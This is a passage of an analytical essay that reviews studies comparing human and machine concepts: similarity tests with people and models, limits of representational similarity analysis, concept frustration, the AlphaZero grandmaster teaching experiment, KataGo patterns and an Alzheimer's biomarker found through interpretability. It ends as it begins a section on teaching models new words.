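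None of these gaps shows that a concept is missing, because a dimension records only what a system relied on in this task with these inputs. The human participants presumably know what a vegetable is, and Du and colleagues suggest that people group vegetables and nuts under food. GPT-3.5 had certainly learned the word "red", but it received a dictionary-style definition of each object, which often doesn't mention colour. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the individual pictures brought its answers closer to people's.

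A model's measured similarity to people also depends on the method used. For Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes pictures and text, the experimenters built one similarity matrix from its odd-one-out answers and another from its activations. The first correlated with the human matrix at 0.70 and the second at 0.42. The activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so the rest of the model may well account for the difference. Even so, either figure alone gives an incomplete account of the model's similarity to people.

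### Categories and their typical members

Psychologists have long known that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. Most people, for instance, consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models share human categories and this structure within them. They digitized data from three classic experiments from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and took word vectors from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

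To compare the categories, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the vectors into as many clusters as people had categories. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at each model's best layer. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores slightly inflates the second figure, but every model did better than chance. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

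The test for typicality was whether the vector for "robin" lay closer to the vector for "bird" than the one for "penguin" did. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.2 for most models. These vectors came from the input layer, before the model has combined a word with any context. The correlations were even weaker at the layers that were best for categories. This is decent evidence that closeness between two word vectors doesn't track typicality, but a probe might still find information about typicality in another direction.

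Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that language models compress their concepts aggressively while people keep rich, "inefficient" ones. They base it on a score for any grouping $C$ of a set of items $X$, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about which item it is. With eight items, two groups of four give 1 bit and four groups of two give 2 bits. The second term is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre of its group, $\bar e_c$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Clusters computed from the models' vectors scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters tested.

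That result was close to inevitable, whatever the relative richness of human and machine concepts. K-means looks for the groups with the smallest spread, which is the score's second term, and it did so using the same model vectors used to compute the score. The human categories came from people who had never seen those vectors. A fairer comparison would also cluster people's own similarity judgements and test how well the human categories fit those. The findings about categories and typicality don't depend on this score. Like the odd-one-out studies, they show that humans and models match better in their broad groupings than in the detail.

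### Training a network towards human similarity

Researchers can try to reorganize a network's representations when their structure differs from that of human representations. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that image networks distinguish dog breeds well but often fail to capture broad relations, such as that dogs and fish are both animals.

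SigLIP's activations matched people's answers on 44.24% of THINGS triplets, where guessing would give 33.3%. A linear transformation of those activations, learned without retraining SigLIP, raised agreement to 61.7%. The highest achievable agreement was about 66.67%, because people disagree with one another. The experimenters then used the transformed SigLIP to label ten million triplets of pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trained other networks to reproduce those labels, including their uncertainty.

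To test these networks, they collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people, with five people per triplet. The table shows how often the networks gave the majority's answer, from the worst network to the best.

| Triplet | Before training | After training | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
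| Three from the same category | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

Before training, the worst network did barely better than guessing on the broadest triplets. After training, every network matched the majority human answer more often than an individual person did. A majority is less erratic than any of its members, so this doesn't mean that the networks are more humanlike than a person. Their uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. On the broadest triplets, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.184 before training and at least 0.479 afterwards.

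Before retraining, one network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Retraining moved the lizards towards other animals. Classifiers that had to learn each class from a single example also did better with the retrained networks in 32 of 40 comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgement has flaws and varies between individuals and cultures, so perfect agreement with it may not be the right goal.

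The first step matters most for deciding which concepts a model has. A linear transformation can't add information about a picture, so if one is enough to raise 44% to 62%, much of what SigLIP needed to judge as people do was already in its activations, but other directions outweighed it. The networks that learned from the teacher also showed the gain on new pictures, so the transformation had not merely memorized the THINGS objects. A low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the human concepts being tested.

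### Similar structure, different function

High similarity scores can also mislead, and one reason is the choice of inputs. If two pictures are nearly identical, almost any network will give them similar activations, even an untrained one. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this can make random networks seem similar even when they behave entirely differently. After a correction for similarity among the inputs, two random networks scored 0.43, compared with 0.72 for a trained network and a further-trained copy of it.

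When two properties always occur together in a set of pictures, such as wolves and snow, two networks can arrange the pictures identically while relying on different properties. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which a measure related to RSA failed to detect that two models used different features. When the researchers generated pictures in which the features no longer occurred together, the measured similarity dropped drastically.

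Even on ideal inputs, RSA looks at only one layer. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that the score depends on nothing except the distances between representations, so whatever the later layers do with them can't affect it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the consequences for the simplest case, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

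$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x, \qquad h = W_1 x.$$

In a two-layer linear network with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden activations $h$ but not the outputs, because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels. For example, suppose two inputs produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If the first unit is multiplied by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10, the activations become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Two inputs that looked unrelated now look almost the same. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to make one network's hidden activations form the outline of an elephant while it still solved its task perfectly.

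Conversely, setting the next layer's weights on the second unit to zero, without changing the hidden layer, leaves the similarity matrix and its correlation with human judgements the same, but the second unit can no longer affect the output. A network can therefore have a perfect RSA score even though its output doesn't depend on the distinction people care about. In nonlinear networks trained on known tasks, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that RSA scores didn't cleanly reflect which tasks two networks had in common.

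Braun and colleagues give some grounds for expecting trained networks to avoid such odd arrangements. Among all the solutions to a task, those with the smallest total weights share one similarity matrix, which the training data fully determine. Networks that must tolerate random disturbance of their weights also need representations specific to the task, but tolerating noisy inputs or generalizing well does not require them. So similarity can be informative about function when networks are under pressure to keep their weights small or to tolerate weight disturbance, but researchers have to show that these pressures were present.

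In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) found that the matrix can vary even under much tighter restrictions. Their simplest example has four units that respond to compass directions, each most strongly to its own preferred direction. If the preferences are north, east, south and west, each of those four directions activates a single unit, and the similarity between neighbouring directions is 0. If all the preferences are rotated by 45 degrees, each direction activates two units. Neighbours then share one active unit, so their similarity rises to 0.5. Both versions encode direction equally well, so for a task with no special compass points, RSA would report a difference that has no functional meaning.

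### When a hidden concept upsets the known ones

RSA compares relations between items. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to relations between concepts, to detect when a list of human concepts is incomplete. Its introductory example is a traveller who believes that the earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole always means getting farther from the other. But if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances can shrink at once, which the traveller can't make sense of without a third concept, depth.

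The method is meant for concept bottleneck models, which make predictions using only concepts that people chose in advance. Such a model first estimates the known concepts from the activations $a$ of a larger network, $\hat c = Qa$, and then predicts the outcome from $\hat c$ alone. For example, a bird classifier might distinguish a *gull* from a *tern* using only scores for plumage and shape. The model's reasoning is easy to follow, but its predictions are less accurate if the chosen concepts omit something important. Each row of $Q$ is a direction $q_r$ for one known concept. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations gives directions $d_j$ for unlabelled features.

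An ordinary cosine between $q_r$ and $d_j$ gives every part of the activations equal weight, including parts that are irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a third, unrestricted model to predict the outcome. Let $p(a)$ be its predicted probability and $g(a)$ the gradient of its log-odds, which shows the direction in which a small change to the activations would affect the prediction most. They average over activations near the decision boundary, where the model is unsure:

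$$\bar F = \operatorname{mean}\big[\,p(a)(1-p(a))\, g(a) g(a)^\top\big], \qquad \langle q, d\rangle_F = q^\top \bar F\, d.$$

The vectors $q = (1, 1)$ and $d = (1, -1)$ are perpendicular in the ordinary sense. But if only the first coordinate affects the prediction, $\bar F$ gives the second no weight, so the two directions count as identical.

Dividing by the lengths, also measured with $\bar F$, turns this product into a similarity between −1 and 1. Write $Z_{rl}$ for the similarity of two known concepts and $S_{rj}$, $S_{lj}$ for their similarities to an unlabelled feature. The three are frustrated if

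$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\, S_{lj}).$$

If two concepts both decrease as a feature increases, we would expect them to rise and fall together. Suppose the distances to the two poles have a similarity of −0.2 with each other, and similarities of −0.7 and −0.5 to a depth feature. The product of the last two is +0.35, which has the opposite sign to −0.2, and its size measures the severity of the conflict. The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest such value over all the unlabelled features.

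Only the sign of −0.2 affects the result, so −0.6 would give the same 0.35. But similarities of −0.6, −0.7 and −0.5 can't occur together, because they correspond to angles of about 127, 134 and 120 degrees. These add up to 381, and the angles between three directions can't total more than 360. For the same reason, the score for any pair can't exceed 0.5, although its nominal range is 0 to 1.

Parisini and colleagues simulated the traveller's problem 50 times on a round earth, where depth shortens both distances, and 50 times on a flat one, where it affects neither. The task was to predict from a signal whether a treasure lay within a certain radius. The task-weighted score was higher on the round earth (p = 0.0054). The version with ordinary cosines did not differ significantly between the two worlds (p = 0.118), though this doesn't rule out a difference. A larger test with 600 artificial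 datasets gave the same pattern, and frustration also lowered the accuracy of the bottleneck models in that test. Unrestricted models did about as well whether the hidden concepts opposed or reinforced the relations among the known ones, so the drop in accuracy came from the list of concepts rather than from a harder task.

The tests on real data used two sets of three concepts:

- **Sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines.** Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but the hidden concept, intensity of sentiment, rises with both.
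- **Gulls and terns in photographs.** White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together. The hidden concept, a solid wing pattern, goes with the first and against the second.

In each case the experimenters trained one bottleneck model on the first two concepts and another on all three. Adding the third reduced the frustration between the first two, while the ordinary cosines showed no such change. The reported p-value was 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value came from ten rounds of cross-validation, which reuse most of the same data and so aren't independent.

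These tests also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. The experimenters picked triplets they already knew to be frustrated, and the hidden concepts were ordinary human ones they had labels for. Nobody has yet used the method to find a previously unknown concept.

The method assumes that the known concepts are linear in the activations, and its theory of accuracy also assumes that concepts and activations follow normal distributions. It uses the most conflicting feature in the dictionary, so a larger dictionary makes a chance conflict more likely. The score also depends on the unrestricted model that supplies $\bar F$, which in these experiments was a small network with one hidden layer. If that model were linear, $g$ would point the same way for every input. All similarities would then be 1 or −1, their signs would always agree, and the method could never detect frustration,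 no matter how many concepts the list left out.

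## Machine-only concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts in M − H and teach them to people. They extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero's activations without human labels, filtered them for usefulness and novelty, and presented some of the remaining ones to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. All four did better after the lesson. The strength of this evidence depends on each step of the procedure.

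For any chess position, AlphaZero's network outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search uses both. Schut and colleagues used the search as well as the network because they wanted to find what they call dynamic concepts, which motivate a plan over several moves and can't be seen in a single position.

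### From a line of play to a vector

The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, which means the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The knowledge needed to choose the best move in these positions was probably learned late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary.

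For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and others that it rejects. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at some layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same depth in a rejected line. The method looks for a vector $v$ that scores the chosen line at least as high at every step:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

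Here $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimizing it pushes most entries to zero, which makes the concept minimal. Rejected lines can branch off at the start or a few moves later, and each one adds constraints. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality reverses. The experimenters ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

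As printed, the problem has a useless solution, the zero vector, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. A working version needs another constraint, such as a minimum margin. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the rejected one. If the chosen line must score at least 1 higher, the solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, which uses only the first unit.

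Vectors like this are easy to find. Layer 19, which the experimenters examined most closely, has 16,384 units, and one position supplies far fewer constraints, so some vector will almost always fit, whether or not a general idea is behind the move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so the case for new concepts depends on the filters.

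### Teaching an earlier copy of AlphaZero

They tested whether a concept was useful by checking whether a weaker network, the student, could learn it from examples. For the examples, they searched for other positions in which the same $v$ scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They called these positions prototypes and divided them at random into a training set and a test set. The student was a saved copy of AlphaZero that matched the finished network's best move in fewer than 20% of such positions.

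Training adjusted the student's policy $\pi_s$ to match the teacher's policy $\pi_t$ on the training prototypes, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x_i), \pi_s(x_i)\big),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The experimenters then counted how often student and teacher chose the same top move in the test set. The student never received $v$ itself, which served only to select the positions. If the student improves on prototypes it has not seen, they must have something learnable in common.

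This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% requirement for the student, so many candidates may have dropped out because the available copies already played those positions too well, rather than because the teaching failed.

For comparison, other students were trained on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play. This is good evidence that the prototypes are efficient teaching material. But the students taught with prototypes also did better than the others on random positions, so at least some of what they learned was useful well beyond the concept they were taught.

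The student also had AlphaZero's architecture and an earlier version of its weights, so it may already have had most of what it needed. A person starts with different concepts, so a lesson that works on the student might not work on a person.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

To decide where to look for new concepts, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between grandmasters. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and, for each layer, stacked the activations from each set into a matrix with one row per position. They used the rank of each matrix, which is the number of independent directions its rows span, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

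| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games at layer 19 and 227 more at layer 23, so the search for concepts focused on those layers. At the input, before the network has processed the board, AlphaZero's games span slightly fewer directions than human games. Schut and colleagues infer that the difference at the later layers is not explained by a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games.

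A small example shows why this inference is unsafe. Suppose a position is described by two numbers, which record whether each of two pieces stands on a certain square, and that human games contain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), while AlphaZero's games also contain (1, 1). The rank of the input is 2 in both cases. Adding a unit that responds only when both pieces are in place turns the human positions into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which still have rank 2. AlphaZero's extra position becomes (1, 1, 1), which raises the rank of its positions to 3. The additional direction comes from an arrangement of pieces that is missing from the human games, but that a player might understand immediately if shown it.

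Comparing ranks also doesn't show that AlphaZero's games contain everything in the human games and more, because each set could span directions that the other lacks.

A separate novelty score tests individual vectors. Let $b_1^h, \ldots, b_k^h$ be $k$ perpendicular directions derived from the activations on human games, and $b_1^a, \ldots, b_k^a$ the corresponding directions for AlphaZero's games. The score is the error in rebuilding $v$ from the human directions minus the error in rebuilding it from AlphaZero's:

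$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i b_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i b_i^a \Big\rVert^2.$$

For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $k = 1$, with the human direction along the first axis and AlphaZero's along the second. The errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the score is 0.28. The experimenters kept a vector only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

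The published formula probably contains a slip. Schut and colleagues decompose each matrix as $Z = U \Sigma V^\top$, a singular value decomposition, and take the directions from the columns of $U$. With one row per position, those columns have one entry for each of the 17,184 positions. At layer 19, however, $v$ has one entry for each of the 16,384 units, so the subtraction is impossible. The columns of $V$ have the right length. The columns of $U$ would too if the matrices had one column per position, so the calculation itself may well have been correct.

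A more serious problem is that the filter accepts any positive difference, however small. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which may have given AlphaZero's directions an advantage. Extracting vectors for familiar concepts such as *material* from the same games and scoring them the same way would show how often concepts that every player has pass the filter.

### Four grandmasters

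In the study with people, each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The experimenters randomly assigned four puzzles per concept to the first test and four to the final one. They never named or described the concepts. Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts, because the puzzles took a long time and the experimenters wanted to try as many concepts as possible.

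| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth grandmaster's final score is uncertain. Schut and colleagues reported it as 44% in the 2023 preprint and reported an improvement of 6 percentage points in the 2025 article. Both figures fit a score of 7 out of 16, but the printed score in the article is 7 out of 15.

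Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small for these counts, because the usual formula would give about 0.32 even if the gains and losses were spread as evenly as possible. The average gain could still be significant with the larger error, but a simpler test gives weaker evidence. If the scores on the ten concepts that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

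Schut and colleagues describe one of the more successful concepts, as far as they can put it into words, as using short-term threats against the opponent's weaknesses to serve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White is better in the resulting position if Black's pawn is on h6 and losing if it isn't.

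In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero played a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and later called the sacrifice "not natural". After the lesson, the grandmaster's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four.

That is a small change. A player with a constant 25% chance on each puzzle would solve none of the first four and at least two of the next four about 8% of the time. Across 13 concepts, at least one such result would probably occur even if nobody had learned anything. The evidence for learning therefore depends on the combined results, and the study can't show which concepts people learned.

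The 2023 preprint also discusses a concept that its grandmaster did not learn, which involved valuing space over material. Players already know that giving up a pawn to gain space can be worthwhile. If this description captures the concept, the grandmaster presumably had trouble recognizing when the sacrifice works, and a few examples may not have been enough to teach that.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

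The study had no comparison group that took both tests without the lesson, or with a lesson on unrelated puzzles. Grandmasters might have improved because they had become used to the task. They could also have noticed that the solutions tended to be slow, counterintuitive moves and started looking for moves of that kind. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players are arguably harder to prime than weaker players because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas.

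This is a reasonable point, but the low scores before the lesson weaken it. The grandmasters were presumably already looking for non-obvious ideas, and they still missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves. Learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to favour could have helped them a lot. The experiment with student networks controlled for this by using lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The same control would work for people. If grandmasters taught one concept improved just as much on puzzles for another, the lesson would have taught them AlphaZero's general style.

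The two tests also had to use different puzzles, because the grandmasters had seen the answers to the first set. The puzzles were allocated at random, which prevents a systematic bias, but with only four per concept in each test, one set can easily be harder than the other by chance. Reversing the order of the sets for half the players studying each concept would have helped, but no two grandmasters studied the same concept. Schut and colleagues list differences in difficulty among the possible confounders and call for a larger study.

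An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible test of whether someone has learned from AlphaZero, which is much stronger than any grandmaster. But another move might be nearly as good, and a player might find AlphaZero's move by calculation alone. The players' written accounts of their thinking help somewhat. One grandmaster explained that the quiet queen move prevented a knight move, protected a pawn and prepared the later sacrifice. This shows that the player understood the plan in that position, but not whether they would recognize the same concept elsewhere.

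### Were the concepts in M − H?

Even if the grandmasters learned every concept, this wouldn't show that the concepts were new to people. Only one grandmaster studied each concept, so the direct evidence that people lacked it is one person's score on four puzzles. The grandmasters also found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, so in those cases they either already had the concept or didn't need it.

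The novelty score, which was meant to cover everyone else, compares two sets of games as represented by AlphaZero's network. Games don't show the ideas that players considered and rejected. Schut and colleagues note in their conclusion that people exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy, while AlphaZero is trained to play optimally. They offer this as a reason human and machine representations might differ, but it is also a reason an idea that people have might be missing from human games.

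Many of the discovered concepts combine ideas players already know, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, in unusual ways. Schut and colleagues argue that a combination can still be new if it comes with its own considerations about when to use it. They add that any description in ordinary language will make a concept sound familiar, because the words already stand for existing ideas. Both points are fair, but they make novelty hard to test. If resemblance to known ideas never counts against a concept, the only evidence that it is new is the novelty score and the reactions of a few players.

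Grandmasters praised some of the ideas, calling them "something new" and one of them a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". However, these comments are about particular moves. It is harder to say what unites the puzzles for one concept, and Schut and colleagues concede that this may not be clear to a human reader. They fitted a graph between the vectors for the discovered concepts and those for known ones, and found that the concept in the bishop and queen puzzles was linked to *space* and *recapture*. These links show which familiar concepts it is related to, but not what it adds to them.

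The best evidence that the puzzles belong together is that they were selected using the same vector and that a student network could generalize from some to others. The method chooses vectors by testing whether a student network can learn from them. It does not include a selective intervention, the kind of evidence discussed earlier for a concept's functional role, which would change AlphaZero's activations along $v$ to see whether the program abandons the relevant plans. Without such a test, $v$ may be a good indicator of positions where a certain kind of plan works, while AlphaZero finds the plan in some other way.

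In the abstract of the published article, Schut and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary human study and a proof of concept, and say the improvements suggest that the concepts are "at the frontier of human understanding". That is easier to defend than the claim that no person had them. The results make it plausible that researchers can use AlphaZero's activations to select positions from which world champions learn something, but they don't identify a particular concept that AlphaZero had and every chess player lacked.

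### Later work on chess and Go

Later papers sometimes cite the result without these qualifications. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which breaks down the computations of a network from the Leela Chess Zero project into sparse features, credits the study with identifying machine-specific concepts that can be transferred to people. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for dynamic concepts and reports a taxonomy of new strategic concepts. Chess players may already know a concept that is newly discovered in a network, so each entry in such a taxonomy would need its own test of novelty. Finding layers where human concepts are hard to detect, as Lomasov and colleagues did, also doesn't show that those layers contain unfamiliar concepts.

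In Go, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for patterns of stones that a network uses to judge a position. They studied KataGo, a free program that has beaten top human players, and set aside its search to examine only the network that estimates the chance of winning. Their method removes stones from the board and records how the estimate changes. Let $v(T)$ now stand for White's advantage, measured as the log-odds of winning, when only the stones in set $T$ remain. The joint effect of a set of stones $S$ is

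$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T).$$

For two stones, $I(S)$ is the advantage with both, minus the advantage with each one alone, plus the advantage with neither. If those values are 1.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, then $I(S) = 1.0$. Most of White's advantage here comes from having the two stones together, so the pair is a candidate for a meaningful shape.

The number of possible sets doubles with each additional stone, so Zhou and colleagues analysed ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and treated the rest of the board as fixed. They added a second type of pattern, which has an effect if any of its stones is present. Between 80% and 85% of the possible patterns had a negligible effect, so a short list could account for the network's estimates. But many of the listed patterns contained a large number of stones, and such patterns tend to be specific to one position. Zhou and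 colleagues therefore looked for smaller groups of stones that recurred within several patterns, and asked professional players to compare the groups' effects with human understanding of the game.

Many of the groups matched what the professionals already believed, but a few conflicted with it. Zhou and colleagues regard the conflicts as new insights into Go. They may be, but the network could also be wrong, since KataGo normally uses a search to check the network's initial estimates. Removing stones can also leave the two sides with unequal numbers, unlike in real games, where the numbers are about the same. Zhou and colleagues found that this imbalance biases the network's estimates and corrected for it, but a pattern measured on boards that would never occur in play still needs to be tested in games.

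There is also evidence that Go players in general have learned from machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues which found that human play improved after superhuman programs appeared, as players broke away from traditional strategies. An experiment with four grandmasters could not show so large a change. However, the players learned from the programs' moves, without anyone first finding a concept in a network's activations. Their improvement doesn't show whether they acquired new concepts, memorized better moves, or became more willing to play moves that tradition discouraged.

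### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

Researchers have also looked inside models of biological data for things scientists don't know. The company Goodfire examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that another company, Prima Mente, had trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

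Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers worked out what the classifier relied on. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both the chemical marks known as methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and estimated how much each feature influenced the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was unexpected, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. Cancer researchers, however, were already using fragment length for early detection.

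The researchers then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training data. They built a simple classifier from these 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate group of patients and controls. It scored 0.78, meaning it had a 78% chance of ranking a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing would score 0.5. Similar classifiers scored 0.55 with methylation alone and 0.54 with estimates of which cells the fragments came from. Combining all three types of data raised the score to 0.84. The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on Parkinson's disease, so it was probably not detecting neurodegeneration in general.

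With 25 people, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the one for methylation from 0.29 to 0.79, so it isn't clear that fragment length is the better signal. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may be related to a confounding factor and not to the disease itself. Validation in larger groups is under way. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page therefore seems premature in describing the result as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

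The result also differs in kind from the concepts that Schut and colleagues were looking for. Biologists already had the concept *fragment length*. If the result holds up, the new knowledge is that fragment length helps to identify Alzheimer's. That fact belongs in M − H only if the circles contain knowledge as well as concepts. The same applies to other biomarkers that models find. For example, MIT's Picower Institute reports that a model called FINGERS-7B has identified new biomarkers for presymptomatic Alzheimer's. A model can find such links by combining measurements that scientists already understand.

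The Alzheimer's study nevertheless has an advantage over the chess study, because its researchers could check their finding against something other than the model. They compared the simple classifier's answers with diagnoses that Pleiades had played no part in making, whereas the grandmasters' answers were counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's. Goodfire's researchers could also state their finding in a sentence, so other laboratories can test it on their own patients without access to the model. Nobody has yet managed to state AlphaZero's concepts clearly enough for chess players to test them without AlphaZero.

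## New words for machine concepts

Researchers could name one of AlphaZero's concepts even if nobody can say what it is, and then work out its meaning by using the name. Hewitt and colleagues proposed this for AI systems in general, in the same position paper where they doubt whether people and models share any concept exactly. They want new words, or neologisms, both to teach models human concepts and to let people refer to concepts that only a model has.

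### The argument

Their first premise is that people and models have different concepts, and they expect the difference to grow as models improve. Their examples, move 37 and AlphaZero's chess concepts, don't establish that people lacked a concept. But the premise requires only that the concepts differ, and one image network's placement of lizards near plants is evidence that they do.

The second premise is that familiar labels make the difference between human and machine concepts easy to miss. Researchers enjoy finding humanlike things in networks, and a label such as "sentiment neuron" encourages them to assume that the neuron matches the human concept. A name such as $\text{sentiment}_M$ reminds them to look for differences. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that we need new words to understand models.

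The warning about labels is sensible, but a new name can also mislead. If the unit does track ordinary sentiment, a special word makes a familiar concept look alien. Even with a new name, researchers still have to learn how the two concepts differ by finding texts where the unit's output doesn't match human readers' judgments.

One objection to coining new words is that existing words can describe anything, if at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be true, but reply that the descriptions could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to explain what a house is every time we mentioned one. Short words also combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good case for the convenience of new words, but it shows only that understanding AI with our existing vocabulary would be slow, not that we *can't* do it, as the paper's title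 claims.

There is some evidence that a word can help a model more than its definition does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three examples of a logical operation on strings of three bits and asked them to complete another. Adding the word "XOR", which names an operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ, raised accuracy much more than adding a description of the rule. But adding "XNOR", the name of the opposite operation, didn't help, and neither did adding its description. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the benefit seems to come from the model having often seen the word used, not from the word being short. A model hasn't seen a newly coined word used, so it has to learn the word through further training.

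### Teaching a model a word

A language model first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Neologism learning adds one entry to this table:

1. Add a new token $w$ and give it an embedding $E_w$, either random or copied from an existing word.
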